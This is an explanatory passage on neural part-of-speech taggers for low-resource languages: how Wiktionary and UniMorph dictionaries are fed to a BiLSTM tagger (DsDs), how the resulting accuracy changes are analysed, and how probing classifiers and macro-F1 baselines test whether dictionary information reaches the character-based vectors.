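# Does dictionary supervision reach the hidden layers of a neural tagger? What visualisation and probing can show

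## Taggers, dictionaries and probes

Part-of-speech tagging assigns a grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective, to every word in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, note that a Greek grammar of about 100 BC already used eight such categories. A program that assigns them is called a tagger, and its output is useful to other language software, including parsers and translation systems.

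Most taggers learn from text that people have labelled by hand, and for most languages no such text exists. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Plank, Klerke and Agić (2018) put the number of languages with a tagger at around 100, or 1% of those spoken. A dictionary that lists each word's possible parts of speech is often easier to find than labelled text, so they studied a neural network that takes such a dictionary as an extra input. They wanted to know whether the dictionary's information stays in that input or whether training with it also changes the network's other internal vectors. Those vectors are lists of numbers with no readable meaning, and one way to examine them is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, that takes them as input.

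### Types, tokens and unseen words

A *token* is one occurrence of a word in running text. A *type* is a distinct word form. "The children play in the play" has six tokens but four types, because "the" and "play" each occur twice. The first "play" is a verb and the second is a noun. A tagger labels tokens, so it has to tag the two occurrences of "play" differently, and its accuracy is the share of tokens that it tags correctly. A dictionary describes types, so its entry for "play" lists both NOUN and VERB without showing which applies in a particular sentence.

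A word like "play" can be a noun or a verb, and a tagger has to use the neighbouring words to choose between them. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) surveys experiments that predicted parts of speech from different kinds of word vector. As one would expect, vectors that took the surrounding sentence into account did better than vectors that stayed the same wherever a word appeared.

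The other persistent problem is words that never occurred in the training text. Plank, Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Models*, trained taggers on hand-labelled text in 22 languages. With pretrained word vectors, their standard model tagged 96.5% of all tokens correctly, but only 83.5% of tokens of words that were not in the training text. Spelling helps somewhat, since an English word that ends in "-ness" is probably a noun. A dictionary can also help if it lists the word.

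### The base tagger

The 2016 network, with small changes, is the *base tagger* in the later dictionary studies. It computes a tag for each word in four steps.

It first looks up a *word embedding*, a vector that represents a word type. Separate training on large amounts of unlabelled text gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The base tagger uses ready-made Polyglot embeddings, which have 64 numbers per word, and keeps them fixed while the rest of the network trains. Plank and Klerke (2019), in *Lexical Resources for Low-Resource PoS Tagging in Neural Times*, found that updating the embeddings during training raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points when the training labels came from human annotators, but lowered it by as much as 1.2 points with the noisier labels that a low-resource language has to rely on.

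The second step turns the word's spelling into a vector. For this the tagger uses a *long short-term memory network*, or LSTM, which processes a sequence one element at a time and updates a running state vector after each element. (The internal design of an LSTM keeps the training signal from fading over long sequences, a problem with simpler recurrent networks.) A *bidirectional* LSTM consists of two of these, one for each direction. Given the letters p-l-a-y, the forward LSTM finishes at "y" and the backward one at "p". The tagger then joins the two final states end to end:

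$$c = c_{\text{forward}} \circ c_{\text{backward}}$$

The symbol ∘ stands for concatenation. In the studies of 2018 and 2019, each state has 32 numbers, so the concatenated vector has 64, as many as the word embedding. This is the *character-based word vector*, the layer that Plank and Klerke probed. The tagger can compute it for any string of letters, including words absent from the training text. It depends only on the spelling, so both tokens of "play" in the example sentence receive the same vector.

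Context enters at the third step. The tagger joins the word embedding and the character-based vector into one input vector $x_i$ for the word at position $i$, and passes the whole sequence of $n$ words to a second bidirectional LSTM. The output at position $i$ is

$$v_i = \text{LSTM}_{\text{forward}}(x_1, \dots, x_i) \circ \text{LSTM}_{\text{backward}}(x_n, \dots, x_i)$$

The forward part summarises the sentence up to and including word $i$, and the backward part summarises it from the end back to word $i$. The two tokens of "play" now have different vectors because different words surround them.

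Finally, an output layer converts $v_i$ into a score for every tag, and the tagger picks the highest-scoring tag at each position separately. An output layer that scores whole sequences of tags did not consistently improve accuracy.

In the 2016 experiments without pretrained embeddings, a tagger that used only word vectors averaged 92.4% accuracy over the 22 languages. Adding character-based vectors, which capture spelling, raised the average to 96.0%.

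A *hidden representation* is any vector that a network computes between its input and its output. In the base tagger, the character-based vector and $v_i$ are both hidden representations. Nobody decides in advance what their individual numbers should stand for. The character-level LSTM starts with uninformative weights, and training adjusts them, along with the weights of the sentence-level LSTM and the output layer, to reduce tagging errors. Any grammatical information in the character-based vectors therefore comes from that training. The Polyglot embeddings, by contrast, may well have held grammatical information before the tagger's training began.

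This design dates from the 2010s. Low-resource taggers in 2025 and 2026 start from large pretrained models. Some researchers fine-tune a multilingual transformer on a small labelled corpus, as Nawaz, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) did for Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, in *Neural POS Tagging for the Low-Resource Saraiki*. Others prompt or fine-tune a general-purpose language model, as Schöffel and Garces Arias (2026) did for medieval Occitan, Catalan and French in *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*.

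### Training labels from other languages

The network still needs labelled sentences to learn from. In *Distant Supervision from Disparate Sources for Low-Resource Part-of-Speech Tagging*, Plank and Agić (2018) obtained them by *annotation projection*, which copies tags from languages that already have taggers. This requires parallel text, the same sentences in several languages. Their parallel text came from a collection covering more than 300 languages, with 10,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs for each language pair.

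Existing taggers label the sentences of the source languages. Word-alignment software, which needs no labelled data, then estimates which source word corresponds to which word of the target sentence. Every source word aligned with a target word adds to the score of each possible tag. For a tag $l$ and a target word $t$ the total is

$$\text{score}(l \mid t) = \sum_{s} p(l \mid s)\, a(s, t)$$

where $p(l \mid s)$ is the source tagger's confidence in tag $l$ for source word $s$, and $a(s,t)$ is the aligner's confidence that $s$ and $t$ correspond. The tag with the highest total becomes the label.

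Suppose a Croatian word aligns with an English word at confidence 0.8 and with a Danish word at 0.5. If the English tagger gives NOUN a probability of 0.9 and the Danish tagger gives it 0.3, then NOUN scores 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87. If both taggers give the remaining probability to VERB, then VERB scores 0.08 + 0.35 = 0.43. The Croatian word therefore gets the label NOUN, even though the Danish tagger gave VERB a higher probability.

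Labels made this way contain errors from the source taggers, the aligner, and real differences between languages. To reduce the effect of these errors, Plank and Agić computed the share of words in each target sentence that had an aligned counterpart, averaged over 21 source languages. They kept the 5,000 sentences with the highest averages, which gave accuracy about five percentage points higher than 5,000 sentences picked at random. Increasing the number to 10,000 began to make the tagger worse.

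### Two dictionaries

Neither of the dictionaries in these studies was made for tagging. The first comes from Wiktionary, which volunteers write online. In the version that the studies use, it maps each word type to one or more of 12 "universal" tags, so called because the same set serves all languages: adjective, adposition (prepositions and postpositions), adverb, conjunction, determiner, noun, numeral, pronoun, particle, verb, punctuation, and X for everything else. One entry from the Italian dictionary is

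studio: NOUN, VERB

since *studio* can mean "study" or "I study".

UniMorph, the second, is a dictionary of inflection. It covers some 350 languages and records the forms that a word can take, with the grammatical features of each form. An Italian entry is

allenavo: V;IND;PST;1;SG;IPFV

The codes stand for verb, indicative mood, past tense, first person, singular and imperfective aspect. *Allenavo* means roughly "I was training" or "I used to train". UniMorph is thus much more specific than Wiktionary about a word like this. Its level of detail varies by language, with 8 features for English and 38 for Finnish.

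The dictionaries vary widely in size. Among the 21 languages on which Plank and Agić developed their tagger, the Wiktionary lists run from about 2,000 word types for Hindi to 478,000 for Italian. UniMorph has about 4,000 for Romanian and more than 2.3 million for Finnish, and the study had no UniMorph data for Greek or Croatian. Many words in a training text are therefore missing from the dictionary, and which ones depends partly on what volunteers happened to enter.

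The *dictionary-informed tagger*, which Plank and Agić named DsDs for "distant supervision from disparate sources", is the base tagger with a vector for the word's dictionary entry joined to its existing two. This *dictionary vector* is all zeros when the dictionary does not list the word. The spelling component has the same design as in the base tagger and does not receive the dictionary entry as input, so if its vectors differ from the base tagger's in a way that relates to the dictionary, training must have produced the difference.

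### Probes

A probe is a separate classifier that predicts some property from a network's hidden vectors. The researcher first trains the network on its own task and freezes its weights. The researcher then runs words through the network, saves the vectors from one layer, and labels each vector with the property of interest, such as whether the word is plural. The probe, a small classifier, learns to predict the labels from some of these vectors. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and converts it into a probability, is a common choice. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on words it did not see in training and compares its score with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

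The word type is the natural unit for testing a probe on the tagger's character-based vectors. All tokens of a type share one vector, so new tokens of a type seen in training would only repeat vectors the probe was trained on. The sentence-level vectors $v_i$ differ from token to token, so the researcher has to decide whether to test on new tokens or new types.

The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained the classifiers without changing the network itself. They compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many locations. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate in naming the object in a picture fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, almost never rising from one probe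 to the next.

In language research, Plank and Klerke credit the idea to two papers from 2016. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight examined translation networks. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues asked what a single vector for a whole sentence retains of it. Their probes had to predict how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first.

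The length task shows that a probe can recover information that vectors were not designed to record. The probe had to choose among eight ranges of sentence length, and always guessing the most common range would have been right 20% of the time. On vectors from an LSTM, the probe reached 82% to 87%, given enough dimensions. On plain averages of word embeddings it still reached 45% to 65%, which surprised Adi and colleagues, since an average contains no explicit word count. The likely explanation is that word vectors cancel out more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences have shorter vectors. Researchers still use probes on current models. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, trained probes on every layer of seven pretrained language models and found part-of-speech information concentrated in the middle to last layers.

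Plank and Klerke interpret their probe using an intuition from Adi and colleagues that if a classifier can predict a property from the vectors, the vectors must encode it, whereas a failure does not show that the information is absent. The "basic premise" that Adi and colleagues state is about failure. If no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, then the property is not encoded in it, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". That qualification makes the two versions compatible. For example, if a logistic regression uses the tagger's character-based vectors to predict whether new words are plural, and does so well above the baseline, then something in those 64 numbers varies with plurality. If it does no better than the baseline, the numbers may still differ between singular and plural words in a pattern that a weighted sum cannot detect.

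## What the dictionary did for tagging accuracy, and how it could reach other layers

The simplest way to give a tagger a dictionary is to leave the network unchanged and restrict its output. Täckström, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Token and Type Constraints for Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging*, call such restrictions *type constraints*. The tagger may choose only among the tags the dictionary lists for a word, or among all tags if the word is not listed. For words in Wiktionary this left an average of 1.3 tags per token, which Täckström and colleagues still considered substantial uncertainty. An incomplete entry can also rule out the correct tag. In one of their Swedish sentences *några* ("any") is a determiner, but Wiktionary listed it only as a pronoun. Täckström and colleagues also used the constraints during training, whereas Plank and Klerke tested a simpler version that applies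 them only when the trained tagger chooses its tags.

Before training, *retrofitting* moves the embeddings of words that share a dictionary tag closer together. The tagger then starts from these adjusted embeddings.

The dictionary can also be an extra input. In *Improving neural tagging with lexical information*, Sagot and Martínez Alonso (2017) gave the 2016 network an *n-hot vector* for each word, with a 1 for every label in the word's dictionary entry and a 0 for every other possible label. English "house", a noun and a verb, gets two 1s. They trained the network on hand-labelled text in 35 languages. The added input raised average accuracy by 2.59 percentage points when the tagger had no character-based vectors, but by only 0.57 points when it had them. Much of what the dictionary contributes is evidently also available from spelling.

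DsDs replaces the 1s and 0s with learned vectors. For each property in the dictionary (a tag in Wiktionary, a grammatical feature in UniMorph) the network learns a vector of 40 numbers, and it joins these end to end to form the dictionary vector $e_i$. The full input for the word at position $i$ is

$$x_i = w_i \circ c_i \circ e_i$$

where $w_i$ is the word embedding and $c_i$ the character-based vector. In the original experiments of Plank and Agić, the base tagger averaged 83.0% over 21 languages. An n-hot vector made from Wiktionary raised this to 83.4%, learned vectors for the same entries to 83.7%, and learned vectors for both dictionaries to 84.0%.

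### Accuracy over 21 languages

Plank and Klerke repeated the experiment, adding retrofitting to the comparison and cutting the character-level LSTM from 100 to 32 numbers per direction. They measured accuracy on the development sets of Universal Dependencies, a collection of hand-annotated text, and averaged the results of three training runs. The table gives their overall averages and the accuracy for nine of the languages, in percent.

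| Language | Base tagger | Type constraints | Retrofitted embeddings | DsDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 84.1 |
| Hindi | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| Romanian | 84.2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Italian | 92.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Spanish | 90.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| Danish | 89.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 90.1 |
| Czech | 87.5 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 87.4 |
| French | 91.5 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
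| Hungarian | 77.5 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| Greek | 80.9 | 86.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 |

DsDs was the most accurate of the four in 15 languages. Compared with the base tagger, it was more accurate in 16 languages, equally accurate in Persian and less accurate in Czech, French, Hungarian and Greek. The average gain was a modest 0.7 points.

Retrofitting did worse than the base tagger in every language except Persian. One plausible reason is that it moves only the words listed in the dictionary, so a listed noun and an unlisted noun that used to be neighbours may end up far apart.

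The small average gain from type constraints comes entirely from Greek, where accuracy rose by 5.2 points. Over the other 20 languages, the gains and losses cancel out. Greek is also where DsDs did worst, although the Greek dictionary is evidently good, or the constraints would not have helped so much. Plank and Klerke do not explain this outlier. A possible explanation is that type constraints use the tags in each entry directly, while DsDs has to learn which tag an entry implies from training labels projected from other languages. If the projected Greek labels are systematically wrong, DsDs can learn the wrong meaning for a correct entry.

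Plank and Klerke do offer an explanation for Hungarian. They compared each word's Wiktionary entry with its tags in the hand-annotated text, and called the entry *disjoint* if the two shared no tag. Hungarian had the largest share of disjoint entries, and they conclude that so much contradictory information harms the tagger. In Czech, which lost 0.1 points, half the entries were disjoint.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the longer 2018 report by Plank and colleagues, Bulgarian, Norwegian and Polish are among the languages with the most disjoint entries, yet all three gained from the dictionary. Hungarian itself had the second-largest gain of the 21 languages in the original experiments, from 75.6% to 77.9%, with dictionaries of the same size. Contradictory entries therefore cannot be the whole reason for its later loss. The smaller character-level LSTM may have contributed, or results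 for a single language may vary considerably from one set of three runs to the next.

DsDs can probably also tolerate some contradictions. If a dictionary lists every determiner as a pronoun, type constraints will get every determiner wrong, but DsDs can learn from the training sentences that "pronoun" in this dictionary often means determiner. Inconsistent errors are harder to correct, and a count of disjoint entries does not separate them from consistent ones.

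The number of entries mattered less than one might expect. Plank and Klerke trained DsDs with dictionaries of 50 to 1,600 word types, chosen either at random or by frequency. Frequent words were generally the better choice, most clearly in the Romance languages. In Danish, the base tagger reached 89.8%, the 100 most frequent words raised this to 89.93%, and the full dictionary raised it to 90.1%, so the small dictionary delivered less than half of a very small gain. In Italian, the full dictionary was clearly best. Across languages, the gain had almost no relation to the amount of detail in the entries, with a correlation of 0.08 between the number of properties in a dictionary and the improvement.

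### Which words gained

If DsDs only looked words up, its gains would be limited to words in the dictionary. Plank and Klerke therefore divided the development-set tokens into four groups by whether the word type occurred in the training text (*seen*) and whether it was in a dictionary (*listed*).

Accuracy on words that were both seen and listed rose in every language but Hungarian. It also rose on average for words that were seen but unlisted, even though their dictionary vectors are all zeros. Plank and Agić reported in 2018 that accuracy also improved overall on words that were neither seen nor listed. They considered this the more interesting part of their result because it suggested that the dictionary had a benefit "beyond its content". In the replication, however, accuracy on these words fell by an average of 0.08 points, although it still rose in eight languages: Bulgarian, German,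 Greek, English, Finnish, Croatian, Italian and Portuguese.

Greek is an odd member of that list, because its overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Whatever lowered it must have affected words the tagger had seen in training or could look up.

Words that are in neither the training data nor the dictionary are hard for any tagger. Steingrímsson, Kárason and Loftsson (2019), in *Augmenting a BiLSTM tagger with a Morphological Lexicon*, added an n-hot dictionary input to an Icelandic tagger. Overall accuracy rose from 93.25% to 94.84%, but accuracy on unknown words fell from 66.84% to 54.61%. The fall came from a change in which words counted as unknown, not from the tagger becoming worse at guessing. Words listed in the dictionary now counted as known, so the number of unknown tokens in an average test set dropped from 4,036 to 476, and those that remained were more often foreign words, typing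 errors or other irregular forms. Plank and Klerke avoid this problem by comparing both taggers on the same tokens. Their group of unseen, unlisted words is still made up of similar remaining words, though, and which words it includes depends on what each language's dictionary covers.

Better character-based vectors should help most with these words, since they appear in neither the dictionary nor the training data. An average change of about zero is therefore weak evidence against a general improvement in those vectors. The vectors may still have improved in some languages, or something else may have offset an improvement.

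Plank and Klerke nevertheless hypothesised that when a tagger learns with a dictionary, information travels beyond the input and is "propagated through the representation layers", which allows the tagger to generalise beyond the listed words. They tested this by probing the character-based vectors, and Plank and colleagues also plotted the distances between those vectors. Neither study explains how the information would travel. The network's design allows two routes, one forward through the sentence and one backward through training. The account of these routes below is inferred from that design and is not a published finding about DsDs.

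### Forward through the sentence

DsDs computes each character-based vector $c_i$ from spelling alone, so adding or deleting a dictionary entry after training does not change these vectors.

The sentence-level LSTM receives the dictionary vectors, and its output $v_i$ draws on the vectors of all the words in the sentence, so a word missing from the dictionary can benefit from its neighbours' entries.

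Suppose that a sentence contains the phrase "every blicket", that neither word occurred in the training text, and that the dictionary lists "every" as a determiner but does not list "blicket". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the tagger choose only between noun and verb, and let it convert a score $s$ into the probability of a noun by the logistic function

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

in which $e$ is the usual mathematical constant. Without the dictionary the score for "blicket" might be 0, which gives a probability of 0.50. Determiners often come before nouns, so the dictionary vector of "every" might add 1 to the score, and the probability rises to 0.73. The tagger now chooses correctly, with the same word embedding and the same character-based vector for "blicket" as before.

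A gain on unlisted words is therefore not evidence that the character-based vectors have changed. This applies to the gains on seen but unlisted words in Plank and Klerke's breakdown and to the gains in the eight languages that improved on words in neither group. Separating the explanations would take a different experiment, such as changing the neighbours' dictionary entries at test time.

Sagot and Martínez Alonso had already suggested that dictionary information spreads through the context. They found that accuracy on unseen words rose by 8.06 points on average, but by only 1.83 points on those in the dictionary, so the unlisted ones must have gained more. The explanation is sound in principle, but the numbers behind it are doubtful. For Russian they report a gain of 40.87 points on unseen words, to 90.49%, which implies that the tagger without a dictionary got only 49.62% right. Unseen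 words make up 26% of the Russian test text, so a tagger that fails on half of them cannot exceed 87% overall, yet their Russian baseline with character-based vectors reached 95.73%. They probably used the baseline without character-based vectors for the comparison, which scored 84.72%. Such a tagger is very poor at unseen words, listed or not, and much of the apparent gain would then come from adding spelling information.

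### Backward through training

The dictionary can affect the character-based vectors only while the network trains. Training adjusts the weights of the character-level LSTM, written $\theta$ here, in the direction that reduces the loss $L$, a measure of how poorly the tagger predicts the training labels. With the standard cross-entropy loss, $L$ is the sum over all words of the negative logarithm of the probability that the tagger gives to the correct label. The gradient that reaches the character-based vector of word $i$ is

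$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial c_i}\right)^{\!\top} W^{\top} (p_j - y_j)$$

and the gradient for the weights follows from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}$$

In these formulas, $p_j$ is the vector of tag probabilities at position $j$, $y_j$ has a 1 for the training label and 0 for every other tag, and $W$ contains the weights of the output layer. The difference $p_j - y_j$ is the *error signal*, which is close to zero when the tagger gives the training label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls.

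In these formulas, the dictionary vector changes the probabilities $p_j$ and thus the error signal. It also changes $\partial v_j / \partial c_i$, which measures how strongly the sentence-level output responds to the character-based vector. It has no direct effect on $\partial c_i / \partial \theta$, which depends only on the spelling and the current weights.

A single word shows what this can do. Take *allenavo*, the Italian verb form that UniMorph lists, and reduce the task to deciding whether it is a verb. Let the score be a weighted sum of the three input vectors, with weights $u$ on the character-based vector $c$. The correct answer is yes, so the gradient for $c$ is

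$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = (p - 1)\,u$$

Early in training, the word embedding and the spelling might together contribute a score of 0. Without a dictionary, $p$ is then 0.50 and the error signal has size 0.50. If the dictionary vector contributes 2, $p$ rises to 0.88 and the error signal shrinks to 0.12. Because the prediction is already close to correct, the character-level LSTM receives about a quarter of the correction it would have received without the dictionary, and it may never learn the link between the ending *-avo* and verbs as strongly.

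The error signal also shrinks in the base tagger as training succeeds, but there it shrinks because the spelling component and the layers above it have learned to recognise the verb. In DsDs it can shrink before the spelling component has learned much. If this account is right, a dictionary could leave the character-based vectors with less grammatical information than they would have without it.

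Words in the training text that the dictionary doesn't list have a dictionary vector of zero, so in this simplified tagger their error signal stays at 0.50 and the character-level LSTM receives the full correction. Listed and unlisted words therefore train the LSTM with different strength. That difference could leave a trace in the character-based vectors, and a probe might be able to tell the two groups apart even if none of the dictionary's grammatical content had reached those vectors.

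In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) demonstrated the same kind of competition in another model, logistic regression. They generated data in which ten weak features together determined the label, and added one strong feature that was a noisy multiple of their sum. They removed the strong feature at test time. The more informative it had been during training, the more accuracy fell, even though the weak features still contained the information the classifier needed.

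Sutton and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which was to train separate models on different features and combine their predictions. One of their tests used dictionaries (word lists) and spelling features, such as prefixes and suffixes, to find names of people, places and organisations in news text. A single model with both kinds of feature scored 85.45 on F1, the task's standard measure, which combines the share of predicted names that are correct with the share of true names that the model finds. Two separately trained models, one with the word lists and one with the spelling features, scored 86.61 when their predictions were combined. This fits the idea that the word lists had kept the joint model from making full use of spelling, but it is not conclusive, because combining models often improves accuracy for other reasons too.

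These were linear models or close relatives, but the effect also occurs in neural networks. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, the network no longer used vertical position. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) gives a similar analysis for networks that combine sound and images, where the dominant input drives the error $p - y$ toward zero and the encoder for the weaker input stops improving.

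How far this carries over to DsDs is uncertain. In Sutton and colleagues' artificial data, the strong feature was always present during training, so the classifier never had to work without it. DsDs, however, has to tag unlisted words without a dictionary entry throughout its training. The competition should be weakest where the dictionary is small and should do most harm to words that are neither seen nor listed. The average change of −0.08 points on those words is compatible with a small loss offset by help from neighbouring words, but it is equally compatible with no effect.

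A dictionary entry can also increase the error signal. If the dictionary lists *allenavo* only as a noun, its vector might contribute −2 to the score for a verb. The probability of the correct tag is then 0.12, and the error signal grows to 0.88. The character-level LSTM now receives a larger correction than in the base tagger, which trains it to offset the bad entry using the word's spelling. Contradictory entries hurt accuracy, but they could therefore strengthen the grammatical information in the character-based vectors, provided the training label is right. If the entry is right and the projected label is wrong, the larger correction trains the LSTM towards the wrong tag.

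A correct entry can have the same strengthening effect through the factor $\partial v_j / \partial c_i$. An LSTM multiplies some of its internal values by others, so the dictionary vector can make the output more sensitive to the character-based vector. An entry that lists both noun and verb might do this, because spelling then helps show which of the two is more likely. In the example above, where the error signal falls from 0.50 to 0.12, the sensitivity would have to grow to slightly more than four times its size for the total correction to increase. The design allows this but does not guarantee it.

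The architecture therefore does not determine whether the dictionary adds grammatical information to the character-based vectors or removes some. Changing the training procedure could reduce the competition. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) blocks the joint gradient before it reaches the encoders and trains each encoder on a separate loss, computed with the other inputs set to zero. In the tagger, this would mean training the character-level LSTM to predict tags with the word embedding and the dictionary vector set to zero. The spelling component would then receive the full error signal for every word, but the dictionary could no longer influence it.

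To make the dictionary's content reach the spelling component, one can put it in the loss instead of the input. Keita, Homan and Diarra (2025), in *R2T*, did so for Zarma, a language of Niger, with a network much like the base tagger. If the rules allow a set $Y$ of tags for a word, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y)$$

so training raises the total probability of the allowed tags and leaves the choice among them to context. The Zarma word *no*, for example, can be an auxiliary or the verb "to give". The network has no dictionary input that could supply the answer and shrink the error signal. It has to store what it learns about listed words in its own weights, and those of the character-level LSTM are among the ones that training adjusts. This tagger reached 98.2% accuracy without any labelled training sentences, although Keita and colleagues did use 100 labelled sentences to refine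 the rules. They did not examine the character-based vectors, so how much of the knowledge ended up there is unknown.

A tagger can also use the dictionary as both an input and a prediction target. In *Evaluating the Utility of Hand-crafted Features in Sequence Labelling*, Wu, Liu and Cohn (2018) gave a name-finding network part-of-speech tags, word shapes and lists of names as extra inputs, and also trained it to reconstruct them from the output of the sentence-level LSTM. F1 rose from 91.06 to 91.89, compared with 91.17 when the features were only an input and 91.23 when they were only a prediction target. The name lists, the closest counterpart to a dictionary, accounted for little of this gain, since the score without them was still 91.80. Even this design does not ensure that any of the information reaches the character-based vectors, because the sentence-level LSTM receives the features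 directly and can reconstruct them by passing them forward.

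## Predicting from the hidden vectors which words are in the dictionary

The network's design does not determine whether a dictionary changes the character-based vectors, so this has to be tested. Plank and Klerke trained probes on the character-based vectors of the base tagger and of DsDs, and compared how well the probes predicted which words are in the dictionary.

They chose to probe the character-based vectors largely by elimination. The dictionary vector already contains the answer, since it is all zeros for an unlisted word. The word embeddings stay frozen during training, so they are the same in both taggers and a probe would get the same score on each. The output of the sentence-level LSTM differs between the taggers, but in DsDs that LSTM receives the dictionary vector as input, so traces of the dictionary in its output would be no surprise. The character-based vectors can differ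 systematically between the taggers only because of training.

### Two probes

The membership probe predicts whether a word is in the dictionary. In the longer 2018 report, Plank and colleagues say it is meant to detect the "added attention paid to the lexicon" by the network.

A second probe predicts whether a word is long. Plank and Klerke included it because a tagger can learn about word length with or without a dictionary, and because length might help it tell suffixes apart. They took their threshold from LIX, a readability measure. They define a long word as having more than seven characters in the main text, but seven or more in a footnote. Either threshold would apply equally to both taggers.

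Both probes are logistic regressions that learn 65 parameters, one weight for each of the vector's 64 dimensions plus a constant. The vectors are the same size in every tagger and language, so all the probes have the same number of parameters.

The probes used only word types from the projected training text, because training had directly shaped the vectors of these words. Plank and Klerke scored the probes by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the words into ten parts, trains the probe on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. They did this for three separately trained taggers of each kind and averaged the results.

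The score is *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class that the probe finds). A small class counts as much as a large one in the average, which matters when a dictionary lists only a small part of the vocabulary.

### What the probes found

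Plank and Klerke published the scores only as a plot, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size. The vectors of both taggers predicted word length better than a baseline that always guesses the more common class, and those of DsDs did better than those of the base tagger, which Plank and Klerke found "intriguing". Dictionary membership was harder to predict, and the scores varied more between languages. Both taggers again beat the baseline, and DsDs scored higher than the base tagger in every language except Spanish and Croatian. Plank and Klerke took this as confirmation that training with the dictionary had changed the internal representations.

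The base tagger succeeds even though it never had access to the dictionary. Plank and Klerke suggest this is because people tend to add several inflections of a word to a dictionary at once. Forms of the same *lemma*, or base form, have similar spellings and therefore similar character-based vectors. A probe that has learned that *allenavo* ("I was training") is in the dictionary will tend to predict the same for *allenate* ("you train"), which has the same lemma, *allenare*.

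This explanation does not undermine their main argument, which compares the taggers. For a given language, both probes receive the same words, the same labels and vectors of the same size, so if listed words are recognisable by their spelling, that helps both. If the dictionary had no effect on the character-based vectors, DsDs should have scored higher in about half the languages, but it did so in nearly all of them. Plank and Klerke give no significance test for the probes, but a pattern this consistent is reasonably good evidence that the vectors changed.

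A higher score for predicting dictionary membership is much weaker evidence that the change helps with tagging. Adding the dictionary raised tagging accuracy by 1.0 points in Spanish and 1.2 in Croatian, where membership did not become easier to predict, and lowered it by 1.7 points in Greek and 1.3 in Hungarian, where it did. Four languages are too few to establish a relationship, and other parts of the network also affect accuracy, but these results show that a higher membership score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better tagger.

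### How little the baseline requires

The majority baseline is weak because of the way macro F1 treats a class that a classifier never predicts. Let $p$ be the share of words in the larger class. A baseline that always guesses this class has precision $p$ and recall 1 on it, and an F1 of 0 on the other class, so its macro F1 is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If 70% of the words are unlisted, always guessing "unlisted" gives a macro F1 of 0.41. A coin flip labels half of each class correctly, so its F1 is 0.58 on the unlisted words and 0.38 on the listed ones, which gives a macro F1 of 0.48. Guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes, here "unlisted" 70% of the time, gives 0.50 whatever those sizes are.

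| Share of the larger class | Always guess the larger class | Flip a coin | Guess in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A logistic regression trained on meaningless vectors would probably guess the larger class nearly every time and score close to the baseline. But random guessing can score higher. If 70% of words are unlisted, a probe that labels a random 10% of all words as "listed" already scores 0.47. A score slightly above the baseline therefore doesn't show that the vectors contain anything relevant, and 0.50 is a more sensible reference point.

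Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, avoided the problem by balancing the classes. They trained probes to predict from a language model's embeddings whether a word or word piece contains a given letter. For each letter, they discarded enough negative examples that half of the remaining examples contained the letter. Probes trained on random vectors then had macro F1 scores between 47 and 54 out of 100, close to the 50 expected from chance.

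In their 2018 report, Plank and colleagues noticed that membership was unusually easy to predict for French compared with Hebrew and Persian, whose dictionaries they describe as having similarly low coverage. They suggested that the French dictionary might have an "orthographic bias", favouring words with certain spellings. But they also report a substantially higher baseline for Hebrew and Persian. Since the baseline depends only on $p$, the two classes must have been more unequal in size in those languages than in French, so the dictionaries did not cover similar shares of the probed words.

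The coverage figures they refer to are for Wiktionary alone. Plank and Agić counted a word as covered if either Wiktionary or UniMorph listed it, and UniMorph has 274,000 French forms but only 12,000 for Hebrew and 26,000 for Persian. Classes of more equal size could explain some of the French result, because F1 tends to be low for a rare class. An orthographic bias is still plausible. For example, if a dictionary contained many verb forms and few names, its words would be recognisable by their endings.

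### Related words in different folds

If related forms are often in the dictionary together, random folds make the membership task easier than it looks. If *allenavo* is in the test fold and the vocabulary contains one other form of *allenare*, that form is in the training folds nine times out of ten. With two other forms, there is a 99% chance that at least one is in the training folds.

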